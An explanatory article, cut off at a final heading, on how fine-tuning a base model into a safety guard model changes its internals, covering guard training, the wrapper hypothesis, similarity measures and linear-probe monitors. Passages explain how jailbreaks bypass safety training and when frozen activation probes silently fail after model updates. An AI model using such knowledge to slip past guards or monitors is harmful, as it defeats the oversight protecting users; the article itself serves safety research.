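# Does fine-tuning a base model into a safety guard model change its internal representations and attributions?

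## Guard models and the models they are fine-tuned from

A guard model is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It runs alongside another model, usually a chat assistant, and checks users' messages, the assistant's replies, or both. Developers usually make a guard by taking a checkpoint (the saved weights of an existing language model), training it further on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, and releasing the result as a separate model. The original checkpoint is the guard's base model, or parent.

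A guard model gives different outputs from its parent, but it is less clear whether the two differ internally. Fine-tuning may change how the model represents information about harmful text and which words and components its output depends on. Or the parent may already compute everything needed, and fine-tuning only maps the result to a label. In that case, the guard probably shares its parent's blind spots, and a small classifier attached to the parent might do the same job with less compute.

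### Guards and chat models that refuse

Guard models are easy to confuse with chat assistants, most of which have also had safety training. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal alignment, which trains the assistant itself to be helpful and harmless, from external guardrails, which monitor prompts and responses and can do so without changing the assistant's weights. A safety-trained assistant responds to a harmful request by writing a refusal, while a guard model outputs only a verdict on the prompt or response.

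A reply can also be a refusal or an answer without being harmful. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, describe a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning a running program. An assistant that says it can't assist with violence has refused, and one that explains the command has complied, but both replies are harmless. WildGuard, their guard, therefore labels harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals separately. Guard training also does not make a model refuse. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, warn that their guard may produce unsafe language if someone prompts it as a chat model, because it had no safety fine-tuning for chat. Findings about refusal inside chat models are thus indirect evidence about guards.

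Guards can be effective filters. Rao and colleagues cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts built to bypass safety training) from 79.8% to 2.4% by putting WildGuard in front of a model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama Guard 3 reduced violations by 65% on average.

### One classification, step by step

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and many later guards follow its pattern. For each classification, the model receives a single text prompt with four parts. The first is the task type, an instruction to check either the user's messages or the agent's. The second is the policy, a numbered list of unsafe categories, each with a plain description of what is and is not allowed. The third is the conversation, placed between markers. The fourth is the output format, which requires "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories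 on the second.

In Inan and colleagues' worked example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard outputs "safe" when instructed to assess the user, but "unsafe" and the code for criminal planning when instructed to assess the agent. Both runs use the same weights and involve the same subject matter; only the instruction and the part of the conversation it refers to differ.

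"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, the unit of text that a language model processes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first output token serves as a continuous score. An operator can set a threshold on this score, and a higher threshold makes the filter more permissive.

Later guards use the same device with "yes" and "no". In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) discard the rest of the vocabulary and keep only the two raw scores, or logits, for those words. If y is the logit for "yes" and n the logit for "no", the safety score is

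s = e^y / (e^y + e^n) = 1 / (1 + e^−(y − n)).

The second form shows that the verdict depends only on the difference y − n. At Shieldstral's threshold of 0.5, the content is a violation whenever y exceeds n. *ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, Google, 2024) adds a temperature T, which sharpens or flattens the score, and a constant α, which pulls it towards one half. Its evaluation uses T = 1 and α = 0, which reduces the formula to the one above.

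Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted every violated category from a training example's policy and changed the label to "safe", so Llama Guard should detect breaches of the rules listed in its prompt rather than harm in general. Calvi and colleagues extended this approach with contrastive pairs. In one pair, the same text about setting a house on fire while people sleep appears with a question about physical violence (label "yes") and with a question about a neighbouring category (label "no"). A model that relied only on a general signal for harmful text would give the same answer both times and get one wrong. A change in how the guard combines content with policy could therefore explain the internal difference as plausibly as a change in how it represents harm.

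### Training

Guard models are fine-tuned on filled-in prompts labelled with the correct verdict. For Llama Guard, an in-house red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, three quarters of which were used for fine-tuning. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the label is "unsafe", the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives it 0.01. Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Shieldstral's loss is computed only on the verdict token. Any change to the weights that makes the correct token more probable lowers the loss, whether or not it improves the model's internal representation of harm.

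Guard models vary widely in how much fine-tuning they get. Llama Guard was trained for 500 steps, about one pass over its data, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. ShieldGemma used 10,500 examples, WildGuard 86,759, and the generative version of Qwen3Guard more than 1.19 million, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Calvi and colleagues assembled about 54.1 million for Shieldstral, some five thousand times as many as ShieldGemma used. Such different amounts of training are unlikely to change a network's internals in the same way, so a result for one guard is weak evidence about another.

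Some guard models are trained with more than cross-entropy on a verdict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Shield*, first fine-tuned their guard on written risk analyses. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one output over another, to cases where the models labelling the data had disagreed.

Developers can also choose how many weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction, so that the layer computes with W + BA, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The correction can only add combinations of 16 directions to that layer's output. But later layers process that output,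 so a low-rank change in weights does not guarantee a small change in the computation.

Calvi and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Full fine-tuning scored slightly higher on one validation set (87.8 against 87.1) and LoRA on the other (84.4 against 83.9). They found no significant difference overall and kept LoRA because it uses fewer computing resources. Similar scores do not show that the two methods produced models with the same internals.

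### Which parent?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages before fine-tuning it into a guard. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a model that continues text. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests and, in most public releases, to refuse harmful ones. Guards have been fine-tuned from both pretrained-only and instruction-tuned models.

| Guard | Parent | Stage of the parent | Verdict |
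|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | pretrained only | "safe" or "unsafe", with categories |
| WildGuard 7B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | pretrained only | labels for prompt harm, response harm and refusal |
| ShieldGemma 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma 2 IT, same sizes | instruction-tuned | "Yes" or "No" |
| Granite Guardian 2B, 8B | Granite 3.0 Instruct, same sizes | instruction-tuned | "Yes" or "No" |
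| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Qwen3, same sizes | instruction-tuned | safe, controversial or unsafe, with categories |
| Shieldstral 3B | Ministral-3B-Base-2512 | pretrained only, with an instruction-tuned model merged in | "yes" or "no" |

Published descriptions do not always make clear which stage of the parent model was fine-tuned. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calls Llama Guard 3 a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B without giving the stage, while *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) identifies the parent as the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. That fits *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), which describes the general recipe for the series as fine-tuning a pretrained model. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard is built on "the pre-trained Qwen3 models", which could mean either stage. Shieldstral in effect has two parents, because its developers blended the fine-tuned checkpoints with Ministral-3B-Instruct, giving the latter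 a weight of 0.1. Choi and colleagues also list Aegis-Guard, whose developers used LoRA to fine-tune Llama Guard, itself a guard model.

A comparison of a guard model with its parent reflects everything that training changed between them. When the parent is only pretrained, those changes include learning to treat the prompt as a task and to answer in the required format. Inan and colleagues tested the untuned Llama 2 7B on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, and got only malformed outputs, so they set its score to zero. Llama Guard scored 0.626 (area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect). The untuned Ministral-3B never flagged a violation in Calvi and colleagues' tests.

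Neither zero shows that the parent lacked information about harm. A malformed answer shows only that the model failed to follow the required format. A model that always answers "no" at a threshold of 0.5 may still score violating text higher than harmless text. A ranking metric would detect this difference, but the published accuracy, precision and recall do not.

Inan and colleagues also fine-tuned both Llama Guard and the plain Llama 2 7B on growing shares of ToxicChat. Llama Guard needed 20% of the data to match what Llama 2 7B reached with all of it, so its guard training evidently carried over to a different policy. Accuracy curves cannot establish whether that training gave it a better representation of harmful text or only the habit of answering a moderation prompt with a verdict.

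An instruction-tuned parent has already learned much of the format, so the comparison is narrower. However, the parent may also carry the effects of chat safety training. If ShieldGemma's internal representations were nearly identical to Gemma 2 IT's, one could conclude that guard training added little to chat training, but not that pretraining alone had produced those representations. Testing that would require the pretrained Gemma 2 as a third checkpoint.

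A study of how guard training changes a model's internals should compare Llama Guard 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, the base model it was fine-tuned from. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was fine-tuned separately from the same base, so comparing the guard with it would mix the effects of guard training with those of chat training. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) compares Llama Guard models with general Llama models, including both Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version, which is reasonable for a benchmark of behaviour.

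### Inside the network

All the guards in the table are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 2 7B). Each layer computes an update to that vector and adds it on. An attention step brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and position, and a representation is how information about the input is arranged in such vectors.

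After its last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives the logits. Only two rows matter for a yes/no guard, and the difference y − n is the dot product of the final vector with the difference between those rows. What the guard computes about the policy and the conversation therefore affects y − n only if it changes the final vector along that one direction. The readout is the part of the computation that turns a representation into an output.

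Some guards classify text with small heads attached to the model. The streaming Qwen3Guard feeds its last hidden state into one set of heads for the user's prompt and another for each token of the response. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* describes a 2026 family of guards for AI agents in which a team can add a new risk category by training a small head on the frozen model. Attaching such heads to Llama Guard 3 raised F1 by 17.6 points on the developers' multilingual benchmark of user queries. Llama Guard 3's activations therefore apparently hold usable information that its own verdict does not reflect, perhaps because its policy does not cover attacks on agents. The article does not report a test of the same heads on the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, which would be needed to tell whether guard training put the information there.

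The position in the prompt where activations are measured also matters. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so an activation can depend on earlier text but not later text. Llama Guard's policy comes before the conversation, so the activations over the user's words can already reflect which categories are in force. ShieldGemma's template for user prompts puts the user's text before the safety principle, so the activations over that text are the same whichever principle follows. The template is also part of the trained behaviour, and *Granite Guardian* (2024) warns that departing from the prescribed format may produce unexpected outputs. An analysis that feeds a guard model sentences without the template might therefore miss the computation that fine-tuning changed.

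If fine-tuning changes the weights inside the network, some activations will differ from the parent's, if only slightly. (If the guard is a new head on a frozen parent, the activations below the head stay the same.) Researchers therefore have to ask what kind of difference it is, for instance new information or old information in a new position; how large it is compared with what any other fine-tuning of similar length would cause; and whether the verdict depends on it. Even a large difference may not affect the verdict. For example, a guard that only ever outputs a word or two has little use for its parent's ability to write long answers, so that ability could decay and noticeably change the activations without affecting any classification.

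## Changed behaviour and changed mechanism

Fine-tuning can change a model's outputs, representations, attributions and mechanism, but a change in one does not always bring a change in the others. A guard's outputs are its verdicts and the probabilities behind them. An attribution is a score for how much an input token, or a component inside the model, contributed to an output. For example, a high attribution for the word "kill" would mean the word pushed the guard towards "unsafe". (The term can also refer to tracing an output back to training examples.) The mechanism is the series of causal steps from input to output: what each component computes and which later components use the result.

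Representations and mechanisms are easy to confuse. If a classifier trained on a model's activations can tell threats from jokes, the activations hold that information, but the model may never use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information alone, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. To show that a step belongs to the mechanism, researchers have to intervene on it and see whether the output changes.

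A guard's outputs differ from its parent's, so something inside it must differ too. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), two models with different outputs must have different representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But models with similar outputs can still have dissimilar representations.

### Four possible results of guard training

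A feature is a property of the text that a model represents in its activations, such as the presence of a threat. Guard training could do four things with features, alone or in combination.

Fine-tuning could produce a new readout of existing features, in which case the guard would compute the same features as the base model but weigh them differently at the end. It could also amplify existing features, so that a signal for harm becomes larger in the activations and the unchanged later layers respond to it more strongly.

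Guard training could instead connect existing features differently. Suppose the parent model represents both that a message describes arson and that the policy forbids violence, but never compares the two. A guard could learn to compare them in its middle layers and output "unsafe" only when they match. Training on Shieldstral's contrastive pairs, which combine the same text with different policy questions, rewards this kind of change.

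Finally, the guard could learn new features. For example, Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and its base model may have had no feature that matches that category.

Neither a new readout nor amplification adds information, so the guard would still miss anything the base model does not represent. If the guard connects existing features differently, a simple classifier on one layer of the base model might fail even though the base model has all the necessary features. Of these changes, only new features could let a guard detect something the base model did not represent at all.

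### Two guards with the same outputs

Suppose a model measures only two features of a text, harmful intent (x1) and the presence of an alarming keyword (x2), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The base model stores them as h = (x1, x2) and computes the score 0.2·h1 + 1·h2, so it relies mostly on keywords. The question about killing a Python process has x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, and scores 1. A request for help hurting someone that contains no alarming keyword has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and scores 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the base model flags the harmless question and passes the harmful request.

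Guard A keeps h and changes the readout weights to (1, 0.2). Guard B keeps the readout weights (0.2, 1), but its earlier layers now compute h = (5·x1, 0.2·x2). Their scores are

A: 1·x1 + 0.2·x2 = x1 + 0.2·x2

B: 0.2·(5·x1) + 1·(0.2·x2) = x1 + 0.2·x2.

Both guards give the harmful request a score of 1 and the Python question 0.2, and their scores match on every other text. Guard A has a new readout, whereas guard B has amplified the harmful-intent feature fivefold and shrunk the keyword feature to a fifth of its size.

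More test prompts cannot tell these guards apart. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an exact example of this problem from two small networks of noisy binary units. One is recurrent, meaning its units feed back into each other, and the other passes the signal along a chain. At a fixed delay after the input, the two networks have the same probability of producing each output, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them. Recording one interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

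For guards A and B, some internal measurements work and others do not:

| Measurement | Base | Guard A | Guard B | Separates A from B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2·x1 + x2 | x1 + 0.2·x2 | x1 + 0.2·x2 | no |
| Attribution to each input (slope times input) | 0.2·x1, x2 | x1, 0.2·x2 | x1, 0.2·x2 | no |
| Drop in score when h1 is set to 0 | 0.2·x1 | x1 | x1 | no |
| Activations | (x1, x2) | (x1, x2) | (5·x1, 0.2·x2) | yes |
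| Readout weights | (0.2, 1) | (1, 0.2) | (0.2, 1) | yes |
| Rise in score when 1 is added to h1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | yes |
| Score after copying in the base model's h | 0.2·x1 + x2 | x1 + 0.2·x2 | 0.2·x1 + x2 | yes |

In the last row, the base model's activations replace those of each fine-tuned model. Model A still behaves as a guard, so training changed how it uses those activations. Model B reverts to the base model's behaviour, so the change is in the activations themselves.

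The input attributions agree because gradients depend only on the function a network computes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes that attribution methods should satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs should get identical attributions. Gradients meet this requirement because the chain rule gives the slope of the whole function, however the network divides it into steps. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation use finite differences instead and can violate it, so their attributions may differ because of unimportant details of the implementation. A change in gradient-based input attributions between a parent and its guard therefore shows that the function has changed, but not whether the change is in the readout or in the representation.

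A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to test whether a property can be read from them. Probes distinguish the guards if they are trained on the base model and applied unchanged, but not if they are retrained on each model. Retrained probes recover harmful intent perfectly from all three models, since h1 is either x1 or 5·x1. A base-model probe that detects harmful intent when h1 exceeds 0.5 works as before on A, but on B it fires whenever x1 exceeds 0.1. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that ignores rotation and uniform scaling, would also detect the change in B, because B scales its two features unequally.

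Real fine-tuning would probably end somewhere between A and B, since it usually trains many layers at once. Suppose each hidden value in the example depends only on its own input and training takes very small gradient steps. Then, for each hidden value, the square of its incoming weight minus the square of its readout weight stays constant throughout training. Starting from the base model, training ends at h = (1.26·x1, 0.45·x2) with readout weights of (0.79, 0.45), which again gives x1 + 0.2·x2. For harmful intent, most of the change is in the readout, whose weight grows fourfold while the activation grows by about a quarter. For keywords, the change is split evenly between the activation and the readout.

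These guards are two-layer linear networks. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed this class mathematically in *Not all solutions are created equal* and found that neither a network's representation nor its function determines the other. Requiring a network to generalise well or tolerate noisy inputs does not determine its representation, but requiring it to tolerate noise in its weights narrows the possibilities. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the first readout weight changes the harmful request's score by 0.01 in A and by 0.05 in B, because B multiplies the error by a larger activation. If developers plan to round a guard's weights to save memory, fewer representations may therefore be suitable than if it runs at full precision.

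### The wrapper hypothesis

The example shows that different internal changes can produce similar outputs, but not which changes fine-tuning tends to make. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using models whose original abilities they had built in or trained themselves. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a wrapper, a small learned transformation that changes what the model outputs.

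They define a model as having a capability if, for every input in some domain, a linear readout at some layer gives the right answer, whether or not the model's output shows it. A wrapper g turns that answer, f(x), into g(f(x)), which may be a different answer. A capability is strongly relevant to a new task if some wrapper around it solves the task in general, and weakly relevant if the wrapper solves only the fine-tuning examples. For a guard model, recognising harmful intent would be strongly relevant, while recognising alarming keywords would be weakly relevant because it works only as long as keywords and harm occur together.

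Jain and colleagues fine-tuned two kinds of small transformer to count the letter b in a string. They made the first kind with Tracr, a library that compiles a hand-written program into a transformer's weights, so the mechanism before fine-tuning was known exactly. That program counted the letter a. The second kind had about 3 million parameters and first learned five counting and indexing tasks from strings generated at random by the rules of a probabilistic grammar.

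Some of the fine-tuning data contained a deliberate shortcut. In that data, the number of b's was always one more than the number of a's, so a model could get every answer right by counting a's and adding one. The experiments also varied how often the grammar-trained model had counted b during pretraining, which determined how relevant its existing capability was.

The shortcut had a large effect when only 0.1% of the letters to be counted in pretraining were b. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ on data that always contained the shortcut, the model counted b correctly on 99.9% of test strings where the shortcut held and on none where it did not. On strings without the shortcut, its accuracy at counting a fell from 100% to 2.3%. Judged by its outputs alone, the model had replaced its old ability with a new one.

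To look for a wrapper, Jain and colleagues ranked neurons by how much removing them was expected to reduce error on the old task, then deleted the top-ranked ones. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a and reduced its performance on the new task. In the compiled model, deleting a single weight could raise accuracy at counting a by more than 60%. The test was not blind, because they used the old task to choose the neurons, but a few deletions are unlikely to create a counting ability that fine-tuning had removed.

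Results from linear probes were consistent with this. Jain and colleagues trained a probe on the residual stream after each of the fine-tuned model's six blocks. In most settings, the probe predicted the number of a's about as accurately as it did in the pretrained model. Accuracy dropped only when a higher learning rate was combined with a weakly relevant capability.

They also measured how quickly the old ability returned when they retrained the model on the original task. This took 100 to 1,000 steps when the capability was strongly relevant and about 3,000 when it was weakly relevant. A comparison model that had first learned to count b, and so never had the old ability, needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Having once had the ability therefore gave a large advantage in the strong case and a fairly modest one in the weak case. Trying to remove the ability by training the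 model to give wrong answers on the old task barely slowed the recovery.

Another experiment imitated a jailbreak. In pretraining, any of several tokens could prompt the model to count, but fine-tuning used only one of them. After fine-tuning, the model failed to count a when given that token. It still counted a perfectly when given one of the others, provided that pretraining had included enough of b. A guard is likewise fine-tuned on one prompt template, so its behaviour outside that template may stay closer to the parent model's.

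Jain and colleagues repeated the work on a somewhat more realistic model, with 91 million parameters, that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned it in several ways to stop writing plot twists, then retrained it on stories with twists. After one type of fine-tuning, 12% of its stories contained a twist, the same share as for a control model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control, and after 300 steps it was 69% and 44%. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps.

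Some of their results do not fit the wrapper account. When they fine-tuned the compiled counter at their highest learning rate, 10⁻¹, they could not revive the old ability. At 10⁻² and without the shortcut, the model learned to attend to b as well as a. In another compiled model, which sorted letters and returned the fifth largest, three of the four learning rates disrupted the sorting step. The lowest left it intact and changed which position the model read from the sorted list.

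### From toy models to guards

The conclusion that guard training also produces a wrapper assumes that the parent model already has a suitable capability. Jain and colleagues designed their experiments to ensure this. An instruction-tuned parent that refuses harmful requests very likely has a similar capability, and a pretrained one may too. But a guard's policy can require distinctions that no earlier training did. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, for a simple class of network, that fine-tuning can learn a feature absent from pretraining while leaving the old features intact. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the input dimension. So neither a small training set nor the survival of old features rules out new ones.

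This matters because pruning, probing and revival mostly test whether an old ability has survived. If a few hundred steps of training made Llama Guard a fluent chat model again, that would show that its parent's ability to write text had survived, but it would reveal little about how Llama Guard detects harm. Jain and colleagues' shortcut experiment is a better test of mechanism, because the model's failure on strings without the shortcut showed that its new behaviour depended on the old count. An equivalent test for a guard would use texts in which a feature of the parent does not predict the correct verdict, as in the Python question.

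The inference also assumes that guard training is gentle. Jain and colleagues limited their claim to fine-tuning with learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining average. Llama Guard's short run seems to fit, though learning rates are not exactly comparable between models. The claim less clearly extends to Shieldstral, which has a far larger training set. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slower drift in representations, which suggests that short and long runs could have different results. In one of its theoretical models, as in guard A, the features stay fixed and only a linear readout is trained. In that model, each kind of context has its own feature vector at right angles to the others, so training on one kind leaves the outputs for the rest unchanged.

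Another objection is that these are toy tasks. Harm is a matter of degree and depends on the policy, unlike the number of a's in a string. Greater size could make new mechanisms either more or less likely, since a model with 8 billion parameters has more existing features to reuse but also more room for new ones. Fast relearning is also harder to interpret in such a model. Jain and colleagues could compare it with learning in a model that had never had the ability, but nobody has a Llama 3.1 8B that never encountered harmful text. Other researchers have run similar relearning experiments on larger, safety-trained chat models.

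A wrapper is a reasonable first guess for a guard trained briefly on a policy close to what its parent model already learned to refuse, but the toy results give much less reason to expect one in a guard trained heavily on an unusual policy.

### When two mechanisms are the same

Guards A and B have different activations and weights but arguably the same mechanism. Both measure harmful intent and keywords and add them in the proportion 5 to 1. Multiplying h1 by 5 and dividing its readout weight by 5, then doing the reverse for h2, turns A into B. This is like switching from metres to feet.

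The same is true of rotations. Applying a rotation matrix R to both the activations h and the readout weights w doesn't change their dot product, so the score (Rw)·(Rh) still equals w·h. Rotating guard A by 90 degrees gives the activations (−x2, x1) and the readout weights (−0.2, 1), and the score is still x1 + 0.2·x2. The model takes the same steps, even though its first coordinate, which held harmful intent, now holds the keyword feature with its sign reversed.

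Whether the rotated guard has the same mechanism depends on whether a mechanism includes its location. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) includes location, and counts two explanations of a network's behaviour as conflicting if they involve different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the activations. This makes sense within a single network, where deleting a given neuron either affects the output or does not. But the coordinates of two networks trained separately from random starting points have no shared meaning, so a difference in location between them means little.

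A guard is an intermediate case because it starts from its parent's weights and inherits its coordinates. If fine-tuning only rotated the parent's activations, a harm detector built on them would fail on the guard. That rotation matters for reusing such tools, but not for whether the two models share blind spots, because both still compute the same quantities. Short fine-tuning is unlikely to produce a pure rotation, since that would require coordinated changes to many weights without reducing the loss.

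Real transformers also have less of this freedom than the example does. The nonlinear function in a feed-forward step acts on each neuron separately, so rotating those neurons would generally change what the step computes. Normalisation rescales the activation vector before each attention and feed-forward step, so making one feature five times larger makes the others relatively smaller for every later layer. Amplification can therefore have side effects that a new readout avoids, and guards like A and B would no longer be equivalent.

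Even with an agreed definition, researchers may find several mechanisms in one model. Méloux and colleagues trained a very small network to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and tested every candidate explanation. They found several circuits (subsets of the network that account for its behaviour) that reproduced the outputs perfectly, and more than one valid interpretation of a given circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports circuits with different structures but identical functions, in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

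As a result, a researcher could find one circuit in the parent and another in the guard even if both models contain both circuits. This risk may be greatest when the parent is only pretrained. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits are common when a model has low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence is high. A pretrained parent is likely to have low confidence on moderation prompts, which its guard has been trained to answer confidently. The same paper also found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs.

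Counting components can also mislead. He et al. measured the smallest set of attention heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from another prompt, change a model's answer often enough to meet a cutoff. With a 95% cutoff, the size of this set in one language model went from two to three and back during the second half of training, with no matching change in accuracy. A guard may need one more head than its parent only because the smaller set's success rate has fallen from just above the cutoff to just below it.

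## Measuring a change in representations

Researchers compare a guard with its parent by running the same prompts through both checkpoints and recording the activations at one layer and token position. This produces two tables, X for the parent and Y for the guard, with a row for each prompt and a column for each coordinate of the activation. For Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B, each table would have 4,096 columns. A similarity measure reduces the two tables to a single number, so it discards information, which may include what guard training changed.

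### Cosine similarity

The simplest measure compares the parent's activation u for a prompt with the guard's activation v for the same prompt:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Researchers usually average the cosine over prompts and tokens. It ignores length, so a guard that doubled every activation would still score 1. It does depend on the coordinates, so a rotation would lower it even if nothing else had changed.

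Two vectors can differ by a sizeable amount even when their cosine is near 1. If u and v have the same length and a cosine of 0.98, their difference is a fifth as long as either vector. Any component that all activations share also raises the cosine, whatever the text.

Researchers also use the cosine to compare estimated directions, such as the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts in each model. Estimates from limited data are noisy, so the cosine would fall below 1 even if the direction had not changed. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026), which studies models whose weights have been rounded to save memory, calculates the cosine expected for an unchanged direction, called the noise floor. Its simulated values follow κ / (κ + 4), with κ = nρ²/d, where n is the number of examples, d the number of coordinates and ρ the strength of the signal relative to the noise.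 With 512 examples and 4,096 coordinates, the floor is 0.22 for ρ = 3 and 0.97 for ρ = 30. A cosine of 0.22 between a parent's harm direction and its guard's could therefore come from sampling noise alone. The paper also shows that even a reported cosine of 0.996 could lie below its floor, in which case it is no evidence that the direction survived.

### Centred kernel alignment

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare networks. It measures whether prompts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. After subtracting each column's mean from X and Y, the linear version is

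CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains it as a cosine between two centred tables of prompt-to-prompt similarities, one for each model.

Rotation and uniform scaling don't affect CKA, but stretching some directions more than others can. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) contrasts CKA with an older measure that no invertible linear transformation affects. For guards A and B in the earlier example, CKA is 0.71 if harmful intent and keywords vary equally and independently.

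CKA's main weakness is that directions with high variance dominate it. Suppose a parent model has a feature for general subject matter with a variance of 100 and an independent feature for harm with a variance of 1, and fine-tuning erases the harm feature. CKA is then 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100), or 0.99995. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence when they compared neighbouring layers of chat models. In Llama 2 7B Chat, CKA closely followed the three directions of greatest variance on four of five datasets, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.95. A harm signal outside those directions could change a lot with little effect on the score.

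CKA centres the activations, so it also cannot detect a change that adds the same vector to all of them, although a probe with a fixed threshold can.

### Refitted and frozen probes

A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b from the activation h and flags the text when s reaches a threshold T. Researchers often judge probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

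A refitted probe learns new weights w and b from the guard's activations. If it succeeds, information about harm is linearly readable at that layer, though it may lie along a new direction and the guard may not use it. Success at the last layer means little, because the guard's own score, y − n, is already a linear function of the final vector. If the guard's probe does clearly better than one fitted in the same way to the parent, training has made information about harm easier to read, either by adding a feature or by combining existing ones at an earlier layer.

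Models without guard training can do well on this test. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, had six instruction-tuned chat models answer prompts and used Llama Guard 3 8B to label the results. Probes on the chat models' activations predicted those labels with an average AUROC of 0.965 on one dataset and 0.886 on another. Much of the information behind Llama Guard's verdicts could therefore be read from models not trained as guards. The six models included Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but not the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, from which Llama Guard was fine-tuned.

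A frozen probe keeps the weights learned on the parent. If it works on the guard, information about harm is roughly where it was. If it fails but a refitted probe succeeds, the information is still present, but its position or scale has changed. If both fail, harm is no longer linearly readable at that layer, although a probe on a later layer or a nonlinear classifier might recover it.

It seems common for a frozen probe to fail after a model update while a refitted one works. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested frozen probes after several kinds of update and found that fine-tuning a small share of the weights often made them unreliable, although the signal usually remained in the activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) summarizes that work and notes that, over 42 cases, retraining the probe recovered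 a median of 98% of the AUROC that the frozen one had lost.

The angle between the old and new directions is a poor predictor of whether a frozen probe will fail. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that safety directions rotated by 30° to 35° when models were trained on the outputs of other models, yet the frozen probes' AUROC changed by no more than about 0.01. After a 30° rotation, the old and new directions still have a cosine of 0.87, which may be enough to rank prompts correctly. Other directions in the same models rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation is not evidence of a change specific to safety.

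Bakker and Louizos described each activation by its angles to a fixed set of reference texts, rather than in the model's native coordinates, and trained probes on those angles. On average, probes moved to a different model kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC. Some transfers failed even though the probed property was easy to read in the new model, so a failed transfer shows only that the two models arrange the information differently.

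### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

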